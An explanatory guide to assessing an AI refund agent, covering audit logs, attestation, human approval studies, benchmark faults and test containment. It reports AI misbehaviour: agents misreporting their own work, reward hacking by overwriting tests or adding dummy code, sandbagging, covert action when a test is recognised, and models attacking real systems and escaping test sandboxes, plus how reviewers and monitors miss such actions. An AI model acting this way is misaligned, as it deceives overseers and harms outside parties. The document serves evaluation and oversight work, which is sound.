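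Agents' reports of their own work leave out even more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents reported only about one in eleven of their actions, whether the session went well or badly. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report shifted back towards that plan. An organisation that kept only these reports would lose most of the evidence of what its agents did, possibly including their mistakes.

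A second model's explanations of an agent's actions may be no better than the agent's own. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) used language models to explain the actions of an agent that managed a simulated electricity supply. When they fed the agent false readings, none of 30 explanations flagged the problem. When the agent took a clearly wrong action, the explainers justified it 80% to 95% of the time. The explainers were older models, with only 20 cases for each, but their fluent explanations would have misled an operator who had nothing else to read.

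Written reasoning still has some value. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers edited an agent's reasoning while it moved around a simple grid world. The edits strongly changed which actions it preferred, so the text helped cause the agent's actions, at least in that setting.

An agent's stated reasons are best treated as useful but unverified evidence. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares them to doctors' case notes, which auditors use even though doctors write them about their own work, and proposes checking them against what the agent did. If the refund agent wrote that it had found no earlier refund, the log should contain a search for one.

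Replaying the case gives better evidence of the cause. The assessor restores the same versions, memory and inputs, then runs the claim 20 times with the old returns page and 20 times with the current one. If the agent pays the refund 19 times with the old page and once with the current one, the old page almost certainly caused the refund. Replay works only while the old model version is available, so the model developer should give notice before retiring it.

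### Hashes, hardware and TRACE

Records are useful as evidence only if any change to them can be detected. In December 2025, *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba) still listed the lack of signed, tamper-evident logs as a gap in AI governance.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file or record. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, and changing one digit of the record produces a completely different string. In Sharif's format, each entry contains the hash of the one before:

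*link in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)*

If someone changes £900 to £90 in entry 500, its hash no longer matches the link in entry 501, and a checking program reports a break. A forger could avoid this by recalculating every later link. The shop can detect that by sending the latest hash to an outside party every hour, since the forged chain would no longer match the outsider's copy. Another IETF draft goes further by having a custodian independent of the agent's operator hold the chain of records.

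A chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, or an entry that was false when it was written. Whether the log is complete and accurate depends on the software that writes it, and hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software that was. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the cloud company's administrators can't read. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key protected by the chip. The outsider compares this hash with that of the approved program, and a mismatch means different software was running.

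TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a common format for such evidence. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute and introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for the specification. The project's page, *TRACE v0.1*, describes the specification as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0.

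The sample record on that page describes a payments agent. It identifies the agent and model and contains hashes of the running software and the rules in force. It also records whether the system was enforcing those rules, how sensitive the data was, and how many tool calls the agent made.

OPAQUE argues that written policies do not prove which controls stayed in force (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). If TRACE covers the refund limit, the hash would reveal a harness that allows refunds of £500 when the written policy allows only £50.

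But TRACE does not prove that an agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, as Mboizi (2026) notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*. The ten injected payments of £49 could all have valid TRACE records, because the approved software was running with the approved rules. TRACE also does not record the model's reasoning and cannot protect the hardware from side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

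The sample record contains only a hash and a count of the tool calls, so the second assessor would still need the full log. The shop's model runs on the vendor's servers, where the shop's hardware can't check it, so the vendor would have to supply that evidence.

### Full records and privacy

The records used to explain a refund also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifiers linking records across services could let someone follow a customer's activity from one service to another.

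Sharif would log only the hashes of raw messages. The messages themselves would go into a separate store with tighter access, so the shop could delete them without changing the log. If a log entry itself must be deleted, a marker with the original hash replaces it, so the rest of the chain can still be checked.

Although a hash can't be reversed, someone can guess the original data and check whether the guess produces the same hash. There are only 5,000 possible refunds from 1p to £50, and a laptop can hash them all almost instantly. The shop should therefore add a long random value to each item before hashing it, and keep that value with the raw data.

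Deletion markers also let a dishonest employee remove evidence under the pretext of a privacy request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to review any request to delete logs. At the shop, the reviewer should not be the agent's owner, since the records may show her mistakes.

Some conflict remains, because the shop can't use deleted messages to explain a refund. If customers have six months to complain and the shop deletes messages after 30 days, it will fail the reconstruction test for most of that period. It could keep messages for the full six months, restrict access to people handling a dispute, and record each time someone opens a message. Goli points out that an agent needs far less logging if it only summarises public documents.

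### Disclosure, complaints and correction

Customers can't challenge an automated decision if they don't know about it. The agent's first message should identify it as an automated agent acting for the shop. Every refusal should give the reason and a way to reach an employee. The assessor asks the agent in several ways whether it is human, and any false answer is a failure. She then tries to reach an employee after a refusal, using only what a customer can see.

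The employee who handles the complaint needs the case records and the power to overturn the decision. If the complaint goes back to the same agent, the agent may rely on the same outdated page and repeat the mistake. The agent's memory also needs to be corrected, because a note that the customer made a false claim could count against her next claim.

People outside the shop may be harmed without knowing an agent was involved. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency affected, received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. The shop should set a deadline for telling people about harm it discovers, such as three days after learning that the agent has disclosed someone's address.

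One complaint may also reveal a fault that affected other customers. If the agent refused Ben because it had read an outdated returns page, the shop can search the log for every case that used that version of the page. It can then pay the customers who never complained. To test this, the assessor stages five wrong refusals with the same cause, complains about one, and checks whether the shop finds the other four.

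## Testing whether human approval works

The shop's rule for refunds above £50 depends on an employee noticing when a refund is wrong. Many criteria also depend on a person noticing an agent's mistakes. For example, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), an MLCommons proposal for grading agents, calls an agent "controlled" only if it gets explicit consent before actions with serious or irreversible results and lets the user veto or interrupt it.

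An assessor can confirm in a minute that the approval button exists and that the harness waits for a click. This shows that the agent can't pay without a click, but not that the employee reads the request before clicking. A log full of approvals is little evidence of that either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so careful reviewers would have approved nearly all of them too. Strong evidence would show what reviewers did with requests that the assessor knew were wrong.

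### Why attention fades

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the people who now supervise it lose the practice they would need to step in when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that reliable automation also makes people monitor less. They become complacent, and may accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves.

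Skimming is partly a reasonable response to a good agent. If one refund in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes two minutes, an employee has to check refunds for almost seven hours to find one error. She will probably start to skim long before then, and she has less reason to stop as the agent improves.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers each work on six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. The programmers knew those checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they left unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an assessor learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

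A visible failure seemed to restore programmers' attention, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The pattern fits the theory, though the numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Reviewers outside the laboratory also seem to relax with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. The agents may have improved over the seven months of the study, which would justify some of the rise in approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against assuming that repeated approval shows growing trust, since it may come from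 fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### How many bad requests people catch

Three other experiments from 2026 measured how people respond to bad requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gave people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. One group had to approve or deny all 18 of the assistant's actions, seven of which went beyond the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and varied what the approval screen showed.

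| Experiment | What the reviewers saw | Bad requests or defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A prompt for each command | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code that passed the visible checks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary screen | A short description of the next step | 45% |
| Yan | A plain description of each action | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | The user's restriction, the exact action and its combined effect | 76% |

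The studies' tasks differ too much to rank their results. Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to protect, and the company was making the case for an automatic alternative. People might welcome some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests bad, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. An employee who sees only one wrong refund a week would probably do worse. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

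The design of the screen matters because some bad requests look harmless. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

Adding the exact details, the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps to the approval screen reduced approvals of bad requests from 55% to 32.5%. Also showing the combined effect reduced them to 24.2%, although the further drop could be due to chance. For a refund, the screen might say, "This order already has a £60 refund from Monday. Approving this request would bring the total to £120 for a £60 item." The fullest screen raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of legitimate requests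 fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Some people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. An assessor should therefore check whether the shop's employees can do the same.

### What the Agent Reliability Profile asks for

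Hsu and colleagues want the logs to show that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them, because a deployment moves from tier T2 to T3 when reviewers approve by reflex.

Each of these measures can mislead. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their early reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, even though they commented less. The requests had probably waited longer in a queue. The shop should measure response time from when an employee opens a request, though she might leave it open while doing something else. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is good.

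The Profile's other test avoids this ambiguity. The assessor inserts wrong proposals among the genuine ones, blocks them before they can do any harm, and counts how many the reviewers catch. At the shop, this could work as follows:

1. The assessor copies past claims with known answers and changes one fact in each, such as the amount.
2. The harness marks the copies where reviewers can't see the mark, and never sends them to the payment company or a customer. The assessor checks this block before the test begins.
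3. The shop tells employees that tests will happen, but not when.
4. The assessor spreads the copies over several weeks, because a sudden run of errors would put everyone on alert.
5. The assessor also counts genuine refunds that employees reject, since somebody who rejected everything would catch every error.

Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish employees. The shop could give managers only the team's combined results. Otherwise, employees who fear for their jobs might reject anything unusual, and honest customers would wait longer.

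A new agent has no approval log, so the shop needs a trial period before it can claim T2.

### Fifty wrong refunds

Suppose the shop starts cautiously and has employees approve every refund, however small. During a four-week trial, they review 2,000 genuine proposals and 50 wrong ones, and catch 31 of the wrong ones. (All the figures are invented.)

| Error | Inserted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Amount higher than the price paid | 20 | 18 |
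| Return after the deadline | 15 | 10 |
| Order already refunded | 15 | 3 |
| **Total** | **50** | **31** |

The catch rate is 62%, but with only 50 proposals the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 74%. If the agent gets 40 of its 2,000 refunds wrong and the errors resemble those in the test, employees would stop about 25 of them. The other 15, at £38 each, would cost the shop about £580 a month, compared with £1,520 without any review. But if the agent's real errors were all duplicate refunds, employees would stop only eight of the 40.

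The Profile draft sets no catch rate that separates T2 from T3, and Hsu and colleagues say that any such threshold still needs testing in the field. A catch rate of 62% alone doesn't prove that employees approve by reflex. But if the log also shows a median of four seconds per approval and no edits, the assessor should classify the refund agent as T3. The shop could then no longer rely on the approvals as its main safeguard. It would have to show that its software limits work without them, and that someone competent takes over when the agent asks for help.

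Employees mostly noticed wrong amounts, which were on the screen, and missed duplicates, which they could find only by opening the order's history. A rule in the harness against refunding the same item twice would have stopped 12 of the 19 errors they missed. A second reviewer with the same screen would probably have missed most of those 12 as well.

The results also matter for the £50 rule. If the same employees approve larger refunds just as carelessly, the shop needs a higher cap, perhaps £300, that no single employee can override.

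Inserted errors are only a stand-in for real ones. If the assessor changes £38 to £3,800, almost everyone will notice, and the catch rate will overstate how often people catch real errors. According to Hsu and colleagues, it is an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

### When the agent asks for help

Hsu and colleagues would measure whether an agent in T3 asks for help at the right moments, how soon someone acknowledges the request, and how long that person takes to gain competent control, but they give no target times. They would also record what information the person receives, whether the work done so far is preserved, and what the agent does while it waits.

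Suppose that at 2 p.m. the agent refers a £120 claim for a missing parcel to staff because the courier's record shows a delivery. An employee accepts the case at 2.03. She then finds the courier's photograph, sees that the parcel went to the wrong house, and approves the refund at 2.21. The time to acknowledgement is three minutes, and the time to competent control is 21 minutes.

The assessor has to decide the right answer in advance. If the employee had refused the claim at 2.04, she would have been wrong, and the assessor should record a failure instead of a time of four minutes. Otherwise, quick but careless decisions would improve the average time.

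Some staged cases should arrive at lunchtime or late on a Friday. A long delay may be acceptable if the order stays frozen, but not if the agent keeps retrying the payment. The assessor should also include routine claims, because an agent that asks for help with everything will again send people so many requests that they become careless.

Bainbridge's argument also applies here, because employees who see only the agent's hardest cases will gradually forget what an ordinary claim looks like. The shop could have each employee decide 20 ordinary claims a week without seeing the agent's proposals. This would keep employees in practice and give the shop independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

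### Fewer approvals, a second model or hard limits

The shop could ask for fewer approvals and choose them better. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, so people seem to engage with larger decisions, though they may also reject plans simply because they want something different.

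In Yan's experiment, another group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, which postponed the difficult decisions. A shop with expert rules might do better, but nobody would review a harmful action that the rules classed as low-risk.

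A second model can review actions without fatigue. In Anthropic's study, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model denied seven, and the agent found a safer route in four of those cases, so only three interrupted anyone.

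Both companies tested their own products, and both acknowledge limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead the reviewer, and they do not guarantee security. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had done more than the user had authorised. In these cases, the reviewer usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

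The shop would also have to adapt the method. Anthropic's reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for, which makes sense when the user is a programmer working on her own project. The refund agent's user is a customer who may be trying to cheat the shop, so a second model would have to compare each refund with the shop's rules. Anthropic also hides the results of tool calls from its reviewer so that hostile text in them can't influence it. A reviewer that didn't see the customer's attachments would be safe from a hidden instruction in a delivery note, but it couldn't check whether the kettle in the photograph was cracked.

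Hard limits in software apply equally to the first request and the thousandth. Hossain and colleagues built a gate that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked any action that broke the user's restriction. With one agent, harmful actions went through in 43.3% of attacked runs without the gate and 5% with it. Completed legitimate tasks fell only slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when the gate's records were incomplete and it blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Someone also has to foresee the need for each rule and keep it up to date, and a rule about amounts can't detect whether a customer is lying.

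For refunds, the shop should start with software that can reliably stop duplicates, late returns and payments above a cap. A second model could then compare each remaining claim with the shop's rules and pass doubtful claims and refunds above £50 to an employee. If that left her with 15 decisions a day instead of 100, she would have time to look at the photographs. The assessor would still need to insert wrong proposals among those 15 to see how many she catches, and run others through the second model to see how many it catches.

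## Whether the tests themselves can be trusted

Any of the shop's test results for its refund agent could be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the agent. The scoring may be faulty, the test may differ too much from the shop's daily business, or the model may have detected that no real money is at stake. A test can also do real harm, as several AI companies discovered in the summer of 2026.

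### Passing without doing the task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines ten popular benchmarks for agents and provides a checklist for building better ones. The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means the scorer records a success if, and only if, the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

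One of them was τ-bench, the source of the pass^k measure. Some of its simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent should look up the ticket, read the rule and decline, but the scorer checked only that the booking database had not changed, so an agent that sent empty replies also passed these tasks. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with about 35% for a working agent built on GPT-4o. Only 6% of the shopping tasks had this flaw, so it matters less for the GPT-4o consistency results described earlier.

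| Benchmark | Agent's job | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers under written rules | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal. | 38% for an agent that does no work |
| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work. | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write programs for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data. | About 31 points too high |
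| CVE-Bench | Exploit flaws in websites | The scorer looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran. | About 33 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use websites through a screen | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks. | 28 points too low for one agent |

These figures describe the benchmarks as of mid-2025 and are now mainly useful as a list of mistakes to look for. The OSWorld case shows that a faulty test can also make a good agent look bad.

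The easiest way to check a test is to run it on agents that should fail. Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 200 claims, of which 120 deserve a refund and 80 do not. A program that refuses every claim would score 40%, and one that pays every claim would score 60%. If the refund agent scores 90%, it may have paid all 120 valid claims and also 20 of the 80 invalid ones. The overall score wouldn't show that it wrongly paid a quarter of the invalid claims, so the shop should report results for valid and invalid claims separately, alongside the scores of the two dummy programs.

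Zhu and colleagues also recommend an automatic solver that completes every task correctly. If a script that holds the right answers can't get full marks, the test is faulty. They also want scorers to check what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed. An agent that refunds the right order and then refunds a second one by mistake would pass a test that checked only the first refund.

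The criterion is therefore that the correct script passes every case, both dummy programs score well below the pass mark, and the scorer compares all of the payment company's records with the expected result.

### Agents that aim at the grader

The SWE-Lancer fault did no damage until an agent chose to overwrite the test files. Recent models are more likely to find such openings. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that an automatic grader accepts, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

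Cheating can be hard to detect. akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* describes a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The model had to write a program under a restriction, and it added a variable that did nothing, apparently to pass an automatic check for signs of compliance. Its written reasoning did not mention the trick. Researchers found it with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words.

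An agent could cheat on the shop's tests in similar ways. If it can edit order records, it might change a purchase date so that a late return qualifies. A scorer that relied on the altered record would then mark the payment correct. The scorer should keep its own copy of the original orders where the agent can't read or change it. The assessor should also wipe the test copy between cases, because an agent could use answers left over from one case in the next. In KernelBench, correct answers stayed in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent could read them.

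Some graders are language models, which shops may want to use to judge whether an agent's replies are polite and accurate. Such a grader might give a high mark to a reply that tells the customer "I have checked this against our policy", even if the agent never opened the policy. Before relying on the grader, the assessor should have people mark a sample of the same replies, including some that are confident but wrong, and measure how often their marks match the grader's.

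Assessors tend to investigate failures, but they also have to read transcripts of successful runs, because cheating appears in runs that pass. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with outliers. If an agent fails easy cases and passes hard ones, it may have found a shortcut.

When an assessor catches the agent cheating, the shop should count the run as a failed security test, not just delete and repeat it. The run is weak evidence of whether the agent can process refunds, but it is direct evidence that the agent will falsify a purchase date when that helps it finish a task.

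### The shop's own systems or a shared benchmark

A test in a copy of the shop's own systems, with its rules, tools and kind of customer, gives the shop the most relevant result, but that result is of little use to anyone else. Suppose one shop's agent handles 96% of claims correctly and another's handles 91%. The second agent may be the better one if its shop sells second-hand goods and gets harder claims.

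A shared benchmark tests every agent on the same tasks under the same conditions, so a buyer can compare vendors. But those conditions don't exactly match any buyer's business. A vendor's agent might score 97% on tidy sample orders and do far worse in a shop where one order in ten is a gift paid for by someone other than the recipient.

Hsu and colleagues propose reporting the two kinds of evidence separately. A deployment's Profile rests on tests in its own environment, while a Benchmarked Profile reports results under reference conditions that all institutions share. In McGregor and colleagues' approach, a buyer first uses benchmarks to narrow the field to a few products, then tests those itself. This seems right for the shop, which would not have the resources to set up ten vendors' agents in a copy of its systems.

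One easily missed way a copy can differ from the live system is in how much work the agent may do before it is cut off. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast they seem to improve. If the shop's live harness allows 40 tool calls per claim and the test allows 10, the test understates both the good and the harm the agent can do. A cap on an AI attacker is more dangerous, because it makes the refund agent look harder to fool than it is.

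Realism also conflicts with repeatability. Zhu and colleagues advise freezing the test environment, because changes to live websites broke the OSWorld tasks. But a frozen copy gradually goes out of date. If the courier redesigns its tracking page in March, an agent that passes on February's copy may still misread the new one. The shop can use the frozen copy to compare versions of the agent, and add a smaller set of cases with current pages before each launch.

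### Hidden tasks and rotating tasks

Once a benchmark's tasks are public, they may end up in the training data for developers' next models, or a vendor may tune its product to them. Scores then rise without the agents getting better at the work. McGregor and colleagues propose sharing only selected information about their benchmarks and refreshing the data regularly.

Secrecy makes a benchmark's faults harder for outsiders to find. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks they examined from those with open code, and could hardly have found the same faults in a hidden one. Their checklist therefore encourages developers to publish both tasks and scoring software, with measures against contamination. A benchmark's owner could partly reconcile openness with secrecy by publishing the scoring software, some sample tasks and all retired tasks, and keeping only the current tasks secret.

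Rotating test tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. If an agent scores 92% in spring and 85% on new tasks in autumn, the agent may have got worse or the tasks may be harder. Running the spring version of the agent on the autumn tasks would show which, if the model developer still offers that version. Otherwise, a few secret tasks that stay the same in both rounds allow a rough comparison.

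The shop can build its own test from past claims, with the names and details changed. It should hold back a third of the claims until the final decision and never show them to the vendor. If the agent does clearly worse on the unseen third, somebody has probably tuned it to the rest.

### Models that recognise a test

Details of a test environment can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI described a test in which it put an agent in a closed environment and asked it to find out about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, partly from domain names in the network settings, and inferred the full name of the person running the test. A refund agent might notice that every customer joined on the same day, or that the payment company's address contains the word "sandbox".

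Developers now report how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For each audit transcript, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The score passed the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

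Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they removed passages about being tested and fell when they added such passages. The effect was clear but incomplete. By contrast, *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, in tests by the company Apollo Research, named its testers and called the scenarios traps but still acted covertly. It also deliberately performed worse to avoid losing its deployment.

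A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose an agent breaks a refund rule in a share *r* of cases when it suspects nothing, recognises a share *a* of test cases, and behaves perfectly in those. Then

*measured rate of violations = (1 − a) × r*

With *r* = 4% and *a* = 90%, the test shows 0.4%, a tenth of the rate customers experience. Adding test cases would make this figure more precise but would not correct it.

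Misbehaviour in a test raises the opposite problem, because a developer can argue that the model knew nobody would get hurt. The UK institute examined this argument after a July cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

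Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that everything is simulated. If the refund agent pays a forbidden £49 and writes in its reasoning that the customer is fictional, the shop should still record a failure, because the agent might reach the same conclusion about a real customer.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. In simulations modelled on earlier incidents, Anthropic (2026) found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about what they would do in reality. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree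 on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Simulations alone can't easily settle that disagreement.

The shop can at least measure whether obvious clues that it is a test change the agent's behaviour. It runs the same 200 claims twice, once with customers called "Test User 1" and so on, and once with realistic names, dates and addresses. If the agent breaks the rules in 1% of the first set and 4% of the second, awareness of being tested is affecting its behaviour, and the true rate may be higher than 4%. Equal rates are only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised both sets as tests. A better check is for an employee to review a random sample of live refunds during the first weeks after launch, while payment caps are low, and compare the error rate with the one from the test.

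### Tests that reach real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network and were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real company.

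The cause was different in the UK institute's July test. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents used it to act against real people and organisations. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm. In OpenAI's case, the models broke out of an isolated environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

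These were tests of hacking ability, run without some of the safeguards that customers get, and a refund agent is unlikely to do anything similar. But the security criterion for the refund agent calls for an AI attacker that adapts over a hundred messages. If told to get another customer's address, that attacker may use the courier's real website or email a real employee because that is easiest, so the shop needs the same precautions as a laboratory.

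The network has to enforce isolation, because a prompt cannot block a connection. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt said the test environment was isolated when it was not, which also gave the models a reason to explain away signs that they were attacking real systems. Before each series of tests, the assessor should try to reach several outside addresses from every machine that the agent or the attacker will use, and cancel the test if any address responds. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in November, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

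Each task needs a stated scope and a solution within it. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model could attack. In some of the UK AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so faulty prompts do not fully explain what happened. They are still easy to prevent, because the script that proves a task is solvable for scoring purposes also proves that an agent does not need to leave the test.

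Someone has to watch while the test runs. The UK institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic found one of its four incidents, from January, only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Monitors that Anthropic tested on a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor of network traffic does not depend on what the model writes. The shop needs only one alert, for any connection from the test copy to an address that is not on the list.

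Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the October guidance from CISA, NSA and CAISSI calls for technical controls on test environments, monitoring from outside them, and written policies on when to shut a test down. It warns against relying only on AI systems to restrain the models under test. Testers should also look for anything an agent has left behind, such as notes for later agents. The UK institute had seen one agent leave public messages that others found and used.

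The agencies' most useful rule for the shop would allow AI attackers only where actions beyond the test could not harm critical systems. The shop could be stricter and use them only in a copy with no outside connection. People would then run any test that needs a live connection.

### What a test report should disclose

A reader can't check most of this from a score. Zhu and colleagues found that none of the ten benchmarks met all of their reporting criteria and that eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. The minimum requirements below combine their main criteria with items covering the other problems described above. The entries for the refund agent are invented.

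| What to disclose | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The system under test | Model 4.1, harness 2.3, instructions of 1 December, empty memory; same tools as the live agent |
| The claim that the test supports | The agent applies the refund rules to ordinary consumer claims. The test does not cover trade customers. |
| The setting | Copy of the shop's systems, frozen on 2 December; simulated payment company |
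| Where the tasks came from | 200 altered past claims; the vendor has seen none of them |
| Limits on each run | 40 tool calls for the agent; 100 messages for an attacker |
| Scoring and its known errors | Payment records compared by software; replies graded by a model that agreed with people in 94 of 100 cases |
| Baselines | Never pays: 40%. Always pays: 60%. Correct script: 100%. Shop employees: 93%. |
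| Results | Good and bad claims listed separately, with the number of runs and the margin of error |
| Discarded runs | 60 of 1,000, with the reason for each |
| Cheating and test awareness | Two altered purchase dates; results with and without obvious test clues |
| Containment | Outside connections tried before the test, all blocked; no actions beyond the test |

Assessors should report discarded runs separately because leaving them out can hide failures. Suppose an assessor throws out 60 of 1,000 runs as "technical errors" and reports that the agent succeeded in 95% of the remaining 940, or 893 runs. If the agent itself caused those 60 errors, for instance by getting stuck in a loop, its success rate was 893 out of 1,000, or 89%.

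The report can leave out the text of successful attacks, which would help other attackers, and the hidden tasks, because publishing them would spoil them for future tests. The assessor can give the number and type of successful attacks in the report, send the full text to the shop and the vendor, and let a buyer's own expert inspect the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

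## Pass marks and sample sizes

The shop now has a dozen separate results for its refund agent, some good and some bad. It has to decide whether to deploy the agent as tested, deploy it with restrictions, or reject it. That decision depends on how the shop combines the results and how many runs each result is based on.

### One average or several floors

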